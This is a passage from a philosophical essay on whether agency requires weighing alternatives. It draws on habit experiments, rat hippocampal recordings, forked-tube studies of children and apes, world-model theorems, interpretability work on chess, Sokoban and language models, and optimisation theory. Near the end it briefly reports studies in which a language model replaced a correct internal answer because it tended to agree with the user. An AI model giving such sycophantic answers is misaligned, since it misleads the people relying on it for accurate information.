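The clearest recent evidence of habits in people comes from *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025). Participants switched between two sets of learned responses, and some had practised one set much more than the other. When participants responded within about half a second to a second, those with the extra practice were more likely than the rest to fall back on the practised response. After two and a half to three seconds, this difference had largely gone. So practice may determine what people do before they have had time to consider alternatives,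 without taking away their ability to consider them.

### The wrong turning

Suppose the commuter now drives to work, and one Saturday she sets out for the dentist. At a junction where the dentist is straight on, she turns left towards campus, as she does every weekday. If she had compared the two roads for even a moment, she would have gone straight on. But she checked the mirror and steered, so the turn didn't happen to her in the way a skid would have.

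The turn looks like an action done without weighing alternatives, and the example doesn't depend on laboratory evidence about overtraining. A defender of the weighing criterion could object that the turn is a mistake and therefore a poor example, but she makes the same turn in the same way on an ordinary Monday, when it isn't a mistake.

Skilled action raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a challenge to the standard theory from philosophers who stress how much people do without deliberating. A jazz musician improvising with others, or a person in a lively conversation, responds moment by moment. If each response needed its own mental representation, the person would need an enormous number of very specific ones, so these philosophers explain the responses by the person's dispositions and by direct guidance from the situation.

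Defenders of the standard theory reply that beliefs and desires can guide an action without the person consciously considering them. They add that a skilled person uses ready-made, automatic patterns of movement, called *motor schemata*, to carry out her longer-term intentions. For example, a musician who intends to perform tonight may play each note without considering it first.

These replies work fairly well for the standard theory, but they help the deliberative account less. The musician's intention to play tonight explains why she is on stage, and she may have compared playing with staying at home. But she didn't choose this note from several by predicting how each would sound, unless she did so unconsciously in a fraction of a second. That is possible, and experiments on rats suggest that a brain can represent two alternatives very quickly.

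### Both arms of the maze

Many neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fire mainly when an animal is in one place. Researchers can estimate a rat's location just by recording many of these *place cells* at once, but the estimate is sometimes a place other than where the rat is.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded neural activity in rats running through mazes with T-shaped choices. As a rat chose a path, the location estimated from this activity swept forward along one path and then the other. The sweeps went ahead of the rat more than behind it, which suggests that they represented where it might go rather than where it had just been.

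In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats that had to choose the left or right arm of a maze without a signal showing which was correct. As the rats approached the fork, activity representing the left arm could alternate with activity representing the right about eight times a second, so that each arm was represented for around 125 milliseconds at a time. Kay and colleagues found 141 periods in which the activity switched arms over at least four successive cycles, and 93 of these were individually unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was common while the rats were running, so they didn't need to stop and look around for it to occur. Single cells were also more likely to fire on every other cycle before the rat reached the fork than after it had passed.

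This is close to what a defender of the deliberative account would hope to find. *Thinking about possibilities* (2022) takes such results to mean that even fairly simple mammalian brains can represent two alternatives in their immediate surroundings. But deliberation also requires that the rat evaluate the two paths and choose on that basis. Kay and colleagues found that the activity didn't reliably predict which way the rat would go. The recordings therefore give no evidence that the alternation influences the choice, though they don't rule out deliberation, because a rat giving equal attention to both paths would produce the same pattern.

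The alternation may also have a simpler cause. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (2024) reproduces it in a model of connected place cells that become less responsive after firing. After activity runs down the left arm, the cells there are less ready to fire, so the next sweep tends to go right. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (2026) gets a similar pattern from a neighbouring brain region, where activity sweeps to the left and right of the animal. Neither model requires assigning values to the arms or choosing between them.

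Any comparison a brain makes must have some physical mechanism, and tired cells could be part of it, so the models show only that alternation can occur without deliberation. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* (2022) gives another reason for caution. It finds that the hippocampus represents alternative paths in open spaces as well as at decision points. Those paths could still be options, since a rat in the open may always have a choice of direction. But *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) describes similar activity for places behind the animal, on a path it didn't just take. Such a place is an alternative to where the rat is or has been, but may not be one of its options.

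### Replay and planning

When a rat pauses, a different kind of hippocampal activity occurs, called *replay*, in which place cells fire in a rapid sequence that corresponds to a path through the maze. Some researchers have thought that rats use replay to plan. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, tested this idea on four rats in a maze with eight arms. Only one arm gave a large reward, and after the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to wait at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

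The rats learned the task, but what they replayed had little to do with where they went next. On average, they replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial. When a rat that had already found the reward went to the wrong arm, it hadn't replayed the right arm any less than usual. The rats most often replayed the arm where the reward used to be. While they were searching for the new location, this arm accounted for about 20% of the replays of distant places, compared with 12.5% if all eight arms were equally likely. Replaying it didn't change how likely the rats were to go back there. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to preserve memories of important places and of places the rat hasn't visited recently.

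*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) also found little sign of planning, in a maze where one arm could give the rat a shock. Nearly all the replays in its four rats happened where they got food, and very few came just before a choice. One rat twice replayed a path up an arm with a shock and then a path up the safe arm, which looks like deliberation, but the experimenters had left it no choice on those trials.

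Other evidence favours planning. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) describes an artificial agent that could stop and simulate a route before moving, and finds that replays in rats resembled its simulations. Those rats had to reach a new home location in a maze whose layout changed between sessions, whereas Gillespie and colleagues' rats knew their maze well. Rats may plan when they need to work out a route, but not when they only need to remember which arm to visit.

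Gillespie and colleagues' results don't directly contradict the alternation that Kay and colleagues found, since replay occurs mostly during pauses and the alternation occurs while the animal is moving. But researchers still need to show that either kind of activity affects what a rat chooses. For now, the devaluation experiments are better evidence that rats choose by consequences, although they don't show how quickly or how often rats choose this way.

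### The forked tube

Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a test of whether young children and apes can prepare for two possibilities. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The reward may come out of either exit, and the child or ape can catch it by putting a hand under each.

Redshaw and Suddendorf reported their results in 2016, and *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) summarises this and later studies. Four-year-olds typically cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely cover both on the first trial. Some learn to after several attempts, but some of those later go back to covering only one. Apes and monkeys behave much like two-year-olds, as do elephants tested on their own.

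The first trial matters because children could learn the right behaviour by trial and error in later ones. A child who covers one exit catches the reward about half the time, and a child who covers both always catches it. The simple learner in the mouse's place could learn to cover both without representing either exit.

*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* (2018) points out several advantages of the task. It needs no spoken instructions, both outcomes are equally likely, and covering the second exit takes almost no effort. So if a child covers only one exit, it is probably not because she thought the other wasn't worth the effort. But the paper also notes that she might find it hard to prepare for two events at once, even if both were certain to happen. In that case, her failure to cover both exits would be weak evidence about how she thinks of possibilities.

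Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argue, more radically, that young children lack a concept of possibility, usually until about the age of four. A two-year-old watching the tube imagines the reward coming out on, say, the left. She treats this as what *will* happen rather than as one thing that might, so she has no reason to cover the right.

Their theory also predicts a mistake in a different game. An experimenter hides one coin in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups, and the child picks a cup. Only the single cup is certain to contain a coin. But a child who guesses which cup in the pair holds the other coin, and treats her guess as fact, will think the cup she guessed is just as good. Three-year-olds do often choose a cup from the pair.

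### Chimpanzees and the falling stone

Even if the theory is right about two-year-olds, it may not be right about apes. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees can prepare for alternative outcomes. In their experiment, a chimpanzee had a reward on each of two platforms, and a falling stone might remove one of them. In one condition the tube had an exit over each platform, so either reward might be lost, and in the other it had an exit over only one. The chimpanzees were more likely to protect both rewards when both were at risk.

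*Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024), by the inventors of the forked-tube task, replies that a chimpanzee could do this without thinking "the stone will take the left reward or the right one". It only needs to want both rewards, and to pay more attention to them when there is a tube over each. Chimpanzees sometimes point to both rewards even when they can have only one. The original task avoids this difficulty because there is only one reward to catch.

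This objection is reasonable. It shows that the 2023 experiment can't distinguish a chimpanzee that represents alternatives from one that just wants to keep both pieces of food, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees fail to represent alternatives. Their failures on the original task are also ambiguous, for the same reasons that children's are.

Even if Leahy and Carey are right, toddlers may still be able to weigh alternatives in the sense that matters for agency. The two exits of the tube are places where the reward might come out, whereas the child's options are to cover the left exit, the right exit or both. She may be able to compare these options even if she is wrong about where the reward will come out. If she is convinced that it will come out on the left, she can predict that a hand on the left would catch it and a hand on the right wouldn't, and choose the left for that reason.

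The cartoon experiments support this distinction. Two-year-olds can choose between two pictures according to what each has produced and how much they now want it, but most cover only one exit of the tube. They seem to compare different actions before they can prepare for different results of the same event. A child who imagines only one result for each action would have trouble with the probabilities in Adlam and colleagues' formula, but the basic deliberative account requires only that she predict some result for each option.

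### A capacity that isn't in use

Toddlers and rats can both choose by predicted outcomes, at least sometimes, so they are less of a problem for the deliberative account than they might seem. Habitual behavior is harder for it to explain, such as that of a rat that has been rewarded for 500 presses or a commuter who turns left on a Saturday. Either the rat and the commuter aren't acting at those moments, or an action doesn't require comparing options.

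If habitual and skilled behaviour didn't count as action, much of what people do in a day would merely happen to them, like a nosebleed. It is better to say that agency is a capacity, which nobody has to use all the time. A commuter is an agent because she can weigh alternatives, even if she takes her usual turn at a junction without weighing any.

Some evidence supports this reply. Bouton found that rats with a habit can start responding to the food's value again after an unexpected reward or a move to a different setting. He concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-direction without erasing it. In the experiment on response times, people with a practised response needed only a couple of extra seconds to overcome it.

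However, the reply explains why the commuter is an agent but not why her left turn is an action. If the dentist taps her knee and her leg jerks, she still has the capacity to weigh alternatives, but the jerk isn't something she does.

A defender could add that a movement is an action if the capacity *could have* taken over. The commuter would have braked if she had noticed a cyclist, and she would have gone straight on if she had remembered the dentist, but no amount of thinking would have stopped her leg. This is a plausible way to separate the two. It is also very close to Frankfurt's account of the coasting driver, and like that account it requires no actual comparison. (Even this may let in too much, since you can also decide to hold your breath, and ordinary breathing is at best a borderline case of action.)

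The reply also has an odd consequence for creatures that lose the capacity. An injured rat, for example, might no longer be able to take the results of its actions into account but keep all its habits. It would still walk to the lever, step round an obstacle on the way and press with its paw. On the capacity view, the rat stopped being an agent when it was injured, although it may be doing exactly what a healthy rat with the same habits would do. Few people who saw both rats would say that only the healthy one was pressing the lever.

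The defender can also reply that representing options may be much simpler than having a concept of possibility. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* (2024) treats replay and similar activity as processes that can refer to past or possible future events without awareness that they are past or future. A rat approaching a fork might represent the left path and then the right in this way, without thinking of either as merely possible. If this activity helps the rat choose, it would be weighing alternatives in a modest sense.

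That makes the account more plausible for animals. It would even help with spiders if something similar happened in them, and it could help with skilled action if the musician's brain runs through several notes faster than she can notice. But it can't help with a habit that fails the devaluation test. The overtrained rat would turn down the food it expects, so whatever goes on inside it as it presses, it isn't choosing to press because of that food. A defender who still wants to count the pressing as an action needs a reason other than comparison.

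## Neural networks: what flexible success shows about the inside

A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a rat that presses it because it expects food behave the same way until researchers spoil the food, and then the rat that expects food presses less. A single new situation can therefore show whether an animal is acting on a prediction. Perhaps a system that does well in enough new situations must be predicting what its options would lead to. Artificial neural networks are a good test of this idea because some of them succeed in new situations, and researchers can examine and change every number inside them.

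### A table with every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't show what is going on inside a system. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time you type something, it finds a stored conversation that begins as yours has so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person just by looking up its replies.

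We can do the same with choices. Suppose the commuter has a table that lists "bus" or "walk" for each situation she might wake up to. If the entries are correct, the table always gives the right act. But it doesn't represent what would happen if she took the bus or walked, so it doesn't weigh alternatives.

Adlam and colleagues, who think an agent needs a world model, reply that such a table is infeasible in any complex environment. It would need a row for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, and each added yes-or-no fact would double the number of rows.

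| Yes-or-no facts | Rows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 70 | about 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

She would need 70 facts if the right choice depended on ten facts about each of the last seven mornings. With 300 facts, the table would have more rows than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰).

Adlam and colleagues conclude that a system that chooses well in so many situations must contain something more compact, such as the information that rain makes walking worse and delays make the bus worse. But a compact rule needn't contain any forecasts. "Take the bus if it's raining or you overslept" covers a huge number of rows without representing what the bus would do for her. They would answer that such a rule can only treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, and will fail when features of the situation combine in unexpected ways. That seems right, though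 they accept that in ordinary, non-quantum systems the difference between following such a rule and modelling is a matter of degree.

Infeasible also doesn't mean impossible. Block's argument is about what behaviour guarantees, so it needs only a table that could exist in principle. But if a laptop chooses well in 2³⁰⁰ different situations, we can be sure that it isn't using a table with a row for each. Its behaviour and its size together rule out the table, without telling us what it does instead. (Someone also has to fill in a table. If she works out what each option would lead to, then there was some weighing of alternatives, but she did it and the table didn't.)

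### What adapting to every change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem that applies to a system regardless of its internal structure. In the theorem, an agent makes a decision in an environment of interacting variables, as a doctor does when judging how ill a patient is. An experimenter changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and tells the agent what changed but gives it no practice in the new conditions. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not making the best possible choice.

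If the agent has no regret under any such change, its choices reveal the causal structure behind its utility, meaning which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If it has a little regret, its choices reveal an approximation that may omit weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose that going out without an umbrella is worth 1 to a woman if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, while carrying one is worth 0.7 in any weather. She should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know the usual chance of rain, *p*, tells her that with probability *q* the clouds will be seeded so that it certainly rains. The chance of rain is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. The experimenter raises *q* gradually and finds that she starts taking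 the umbrella at *q* = 0.125. So 0.125 + 0.875*p* = 0.3, and the experimenter can infer from her choices alone that the usual chance of rain is 0.2.

Other changes reveal what causes what. She might normally take the umbrella when her barometer is low, but leave it behind if she hears that somebody has pushed the needle down by hand. Her choices then fit a world in which the weather moves the needle, not the reverse.

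The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. It also assumes that the best choice depends on what the environment is like, and it allows exceptions for a few finely balanced environments. Its most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under changes to every variable that matters, including variables it can't observe, which no real doctor could do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal structure.

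The theorem is about doing well without practice, so it doesn't apply to the simple learner in the mouse's place, which needs dozens of trials to adapt. A system can sometimes adapt to changed consequences without a model, but it needs one to adapt to nearly any change as soon as it is told about it, at least in the sense that an observer could reconstruct the model from its choices.

### What succeeding at long goals requires

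In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result about an environment that stays the same while the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and it always knows which state it is in. Each action has a fixed probability *P* of leading from one given state to another. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

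Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices are enough to work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the mouse on the icy floor keeps its footing with probability 0.75, and δ is 0.1. If the mouse can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most √(0.375/45), or about 0.09. If it can handle goals of depth 5,001, the error is at most about 0.009. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must contain a more accurate model.

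The method extracts the model by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the mouse will try to go right ten times, walking back to the middle after each attempt. Before it starts, it uses its first move to choose between two goals, keeping its footing at most *r* times or more than *r* times. It can't control the ice, so it should choose whichever is more likely. When *r* is 7, the chance of keeping its footing at most seven times is 0.474, and it should choose "more than". When *r* is 8, the chance of at most eight is 0.756, and it should switch. This switch shows that the typical number of successes is 8 out of 10. With a hundred attempts, it would switch at 75, which gives 0.75, a much better estimate of its chance of keeping its footing on each attempt. A mouse that is good but not perfect may switch slightly too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

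The agent needs to be competent only at the *n* goals in the series, not at every goal of that depth. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate on average.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is less than ½. An agent allowed to do worse could choose every bet by coin toss, which would reveal nothing about the environment. He also extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or none of it. Even a blind agent can choose the right bet and then wander at random, because there is no time limit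 and it will eventually make the required number of attempts, though it may not be able to tell when it has succeeded. Its knowledge of the environment matters only for the first move, so a system may contain an accurate model in this sense without ever using it to plan a route.

Richens and colleagues proved that no useful limits on any of the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of a system that looks only one step ahead. When only the immediate result of the next action matters, an agent need only know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether the chances were 70% and 30% or 90% and 10%.

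This matters for the deliberative account, which doesn't require an agent to look more than one step ahead. An engineer built a model into the predictive controller, but we couldn't have inferred that from the controller's success at getting the temperature right an hour ahead, since a switch with well-chosen thresholds might have succeeded just as well.

### Containing a model and using it

Both theorems apply to Block's table. If somebody filled in the right act for every goal and every history, the table would meet the 2025 theorem's assumptions. We could offer it the same bets, note where its entries switched, and work out how slippery the ice was. So the table "contains" a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, though it never predicts anything. The theorem shows only that an observer could calculate such a model from the system's choices.

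Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Adlam and colleagues go further, taking the result to indicate that a network trained on a structured environment must in effect be employing a causal model. The theorem doesn't establish that the network employs the model or that the model is causal. Richens and colleagues themselves point out that succeeding at many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment.

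Part of the trouble is that researchers use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators, simulators and models that predict future observations, and that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a world model. The confusion dates back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As Richens and colleagues explain, the theorem shows only that the best regulator of a certain kind always responds to the same state in the same way, a condition that a regulator could meet by responding identically to every state.

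The newer theorems show that a system can't succeed at enough long goals unless its choices carry detailed information about what its actions would bring about. A system of ordinary size can't store that information in a table with 10⁹⁰ rows. But we have to look inside the system to find out whether it uses the information to compare its options.

Researchers do so in two ways. They can use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something from the numbers inside the network, such as the move the network will make after its next one. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. The recordings of rats approaching a fork had the same weakness. Researchers can also change the numbers and see whether the network's choice changes. Such changes are hard to make precisely in a rat's brain but easy to make in a network.

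### Chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to play chess without searching through possible moves and replies. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a strong chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The network learned to predict these estimates. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

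The network wasn't using a table of memorised positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training. But its success doesn't clearly show that a system can play well without weighing alternatives. To choose a move, the program ran the network once for every legal move and played the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. So it compared its options by forecast, although each forecast was a single number with no details of how the game would continue. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, without estimating the value of each move. The phrase "without explicit search" describes only how the program used the network, and something like a search could still be going on inside the network.

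Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a network with an explicit search, but they studied the network alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White offers a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while choosing the knight's.

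A probe identified White's second move from the network's internal state 92% of the time, but only 15% of the time with an untrained copy of the network. This shows that the information was present in the trained network and that the probe wasn't just solving the puzzles itself.

Leela's network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues then intervened by replacing the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move. When they did this to the square where White's second move would land, the average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Other squares generally had much less effect, apart from the square changed in the altered position and the one where the first move would land.

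In another experiment, they stopped the network from using information about what the piece could do after that second move. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the effect was at least as large as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. So the network was using the consequences of a move it hadn't yet made to choose its current one.

That is good evidence of prediction, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compared several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider more than one sequence of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

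### Solutions that the network discards

A network can also find the best move and play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network, which processes each position in 15 layers. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would have chosen if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at some earlier layer but ended up choosing a different one.

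The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes could still identify White's or Black's move after next, and interventions on its square still made the winning move less likely. But the last layers shifted the choice towards safer moves. A sacrifice was involved in 87.3% of the winning moves, and the network usually replaced these with quieter moves.

To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal state so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions had much smaller effects.

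The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. When given the positions that followed the winning move and the move the network played, it rated the winning move higher in 97% of the puzzles. So the network can evaluate the outcomes correctly and still choose the worse move. A human player might likewise see that a sacrifice wins and be unable to bring herself to play it.

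The network is a less extreme case than the commuter who weighs her options and then walks regardless, because its look-ahead has some influence. In one puzzle, cutting a single connection reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, but other influences outweighed the look-ahead. The deliberative account requires a system to *select* on the basis of its predictions, so finding predictions inside a network doesn't show that it meets this requirement, even when they have some effect on what it does.

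### Changing a network's plan

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban provides stronger evidence that predictions can control a network's choices. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a world model or a procedure for planning.

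Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the same point that the probes began to work well. These findings suggest that the network plans, but the evidence is correlational.

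The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which a box could take either a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route. They then added numbers to its internal state that represented never using the short route and setting off along the long one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the network solved the level by the long route after this change, and after random changes of similar size.

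| Layer changed | Player's route | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of random changes varied widely, but the difference was large in most cases. The network carried out a different plan rather than just making a different next move, so its internal plan was guiding what it did. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports a related intervention on a Sokoban network. On a very large level, the network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed. After the researchers adjusted its weights so that the plan could extend further, it solved the level.

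It is less certain that the network *compares* plans. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it seems to form a direct route, find that it won't work, and switch to a longer one. But revising a plan only when it fails doesn't require comparing two workable plans. The network's preference for short routes doesn't settle the matter either. It appears to build its plans outwards from the boxes and the targets at the same time, and such a search might tend to complete a short route before a longer one without measuring either.

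Even if the network compares them, it does so with fixed weights. It can form new plans when walls appear or disappear, because the walls are in its input. If the rules changed so that walking into a box destroyed it, nothing on the board would show this beforehand, and the network might keep planning as if boxes moved. In this respect it resembles the predictive controller with a fixed model, which failed the reversed-heater test.

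### Language models and the options they write down

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, and sometimes the right piece depends on what comes later. To write "an accountant", it has to produce "an" before "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked in Qwen-3 models for features that represented the later word, then changed those features. In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, this showed that the features helped produce "an" where it was needed. They weren't generally helpful when the right word was "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and the model can get it right without planning. Such features were seldom active in smaller models.

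This is a simple kind of planning that involves looking ahead without comparing alternatives. The model represents a word it is going to write and prepares for it, but it need not have considered any other word.

Tasks with several steps offer more alternatives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for a model's plan in a navigation task, before and after the model has reasoned in writing. The probe has to predict all the steps at once, so it can't guess later steps from earlier ones. With four possible moves at each step, random guessing would get a five-step plan right about once in a thousand attempts. A probe that did much better would show that the plan was present in the model, but researchers would still have to change the plan inside the model to find out whether the model was following it.

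Even when a model writes out its options, it may not be weighing them either. Asked how to get across town, a model may list the bus, the train and a taxi, estimate how long each would take, and recommend the train as the quickest. But it might have recommended the train whatever it wrote, in which case the list would be a justification for the choice and not its basis, as people's stated reasons sometimes are.

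The list could influence the choice, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. To find out whether it does, an experimenter can swap the times for the train and the taxi before the model makes its recommendation. If the model then recommends the taxi, the estimates are affecting its choice. If it still recommends the train, it may be relying on something else, or it may be discounting the new times because they are implausible. She should therefore use made-up places, so that the model has no other information about the journey.

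Sandmann and colleagues point to studies in which the middle layers of a language model held a correct answer that later layers replaced, sometimes because the examples in the prompt were wrong and sometimes because the model tended to agree with the user. In those cases, neither the final answer nor the information inside the model would be enough to show how it chose.

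## Optimisers that look ahead and optimisers that do not

An optimiser is a process that reliably produces results scoring high on some measure. The program that trained the Sokoban network is an optimiser, and it produced a network that plans. Natural selection is another, and it produced every animal that plans. If these processes weigh alternatives, the deliberative account implies that they are agents, but hardly anyone thinks that natural selection does things in the way a person does.

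Optimisers differ in what they compare. A chess program compares moves it hasn't made, while natural selection works through organisms that actually live and reproduce. Some things achieve a result very reliably without comparing anything.

### Bottle caps

Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a system isn't necessarily optimising a quantity just because the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or behaved at random. A bottle would soon lose its water without its cap, but the cap is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in. Filan's liver is a harder case, because it is complicated and does a lot. Without it he would die and his bank balance would suffer, but it isn't optimising his bank balance.

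The definition also leaves out real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts playing really badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is still trying to win. (The case has the same structure as Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones.)

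Filan thinks a better definition would refer to what goes on inside a system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues propose such a definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does no such search, so it isn't an optimiser. Its designer was the optimiser, much as the thermostat's designer did the adapting that the thermostat couldn't do.

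This definition is close to the deliberative account, except that an optimiser may search through things other than its own actions. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Filan wanted a definition that would let people tell from a program's code whether it was optimising. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

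### How natural selection compares

Suppose that 1% of a population carries a variant that leaves 10% more offspring than the ordinary type, and that offspring resemble their parents. If the variant's share is *p*, its share in the next generation is

1.1*p* / (1.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the variant reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, at *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations. After another 48, nearly everyone carries it.

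Selection can act only on variants that already exist. A variant that would leave 50% more offspring cannot spread if no organism carries it. An improvement that needs two changes, each harmful without the other, is also hard to reach, because selection works against each change while they are separate. A chess player can give up a knight now to get checkmate two moves later, but selection cannot favour a change because a later change would make it useful.

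On Arbital, Yudkowsky says it is a fair approximation that spiders weave webs *because* webs will catch prey. Past webs did catch prey, the spiders that wove them left more offspring, and webs still work because flies haven't changed much. As long as the surroundings stay the same, the web looks as if someone had chosen it for its future effects. He therefore calls natural selection "pseudoconsequentialist", like the program that learned to play Pong.

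The difference shows when the surroundings change. Human desires evolved when sex usually led to children eventually, and then people invented reliable birth control. A planner who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible would have revised those desires at once. Under natural selection, the desires change only as people who happen to want children more, and whose children inherit the tendency, leave more offspring. With the 10% advantage above and 25 years to a generation, such a tendency would take about 1,200 years to spread from 1% of people to half of them.

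Still, selection responds to a change in consequences. If the other type starts leaving more offspring, the variant's share falls, whereas if a lottery decided who reproduced, its share would drift with no tendency either way. A population under selection therefore seems to pass the test that Kenton and colleagues set for agents, for the same reason the simple learner in the mouse's place did. The variant's share changes by 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 + 0.1*p*) per generation, which has almost the same form as the learner's average change per trial.

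### Treating selection as an agent

Biologists often write as if evolution involved choices. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways of doing this. One treats an organism as an agent, as when a biologist describes spines as a cactus's strategy for protecting itself. The other treats selection as an agent, a Mother Nature who looks over the available variants and picks the best. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks the first way is well grounded but the second often leads to confusion.

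His main objection to the second is that selection doesn't reliably maximise anything. Suppose the animals in a population share their food, and each leaves three offspring. A cheat who takes food without sharing leaves four, so cheats spread. When everyone cheats, each leaves only two, but an animal that shared would leave only one, so cheating persists. Selection has favoured the more successful type at every stage but made the whole population less successful, which nobody choosing for the population would have done.

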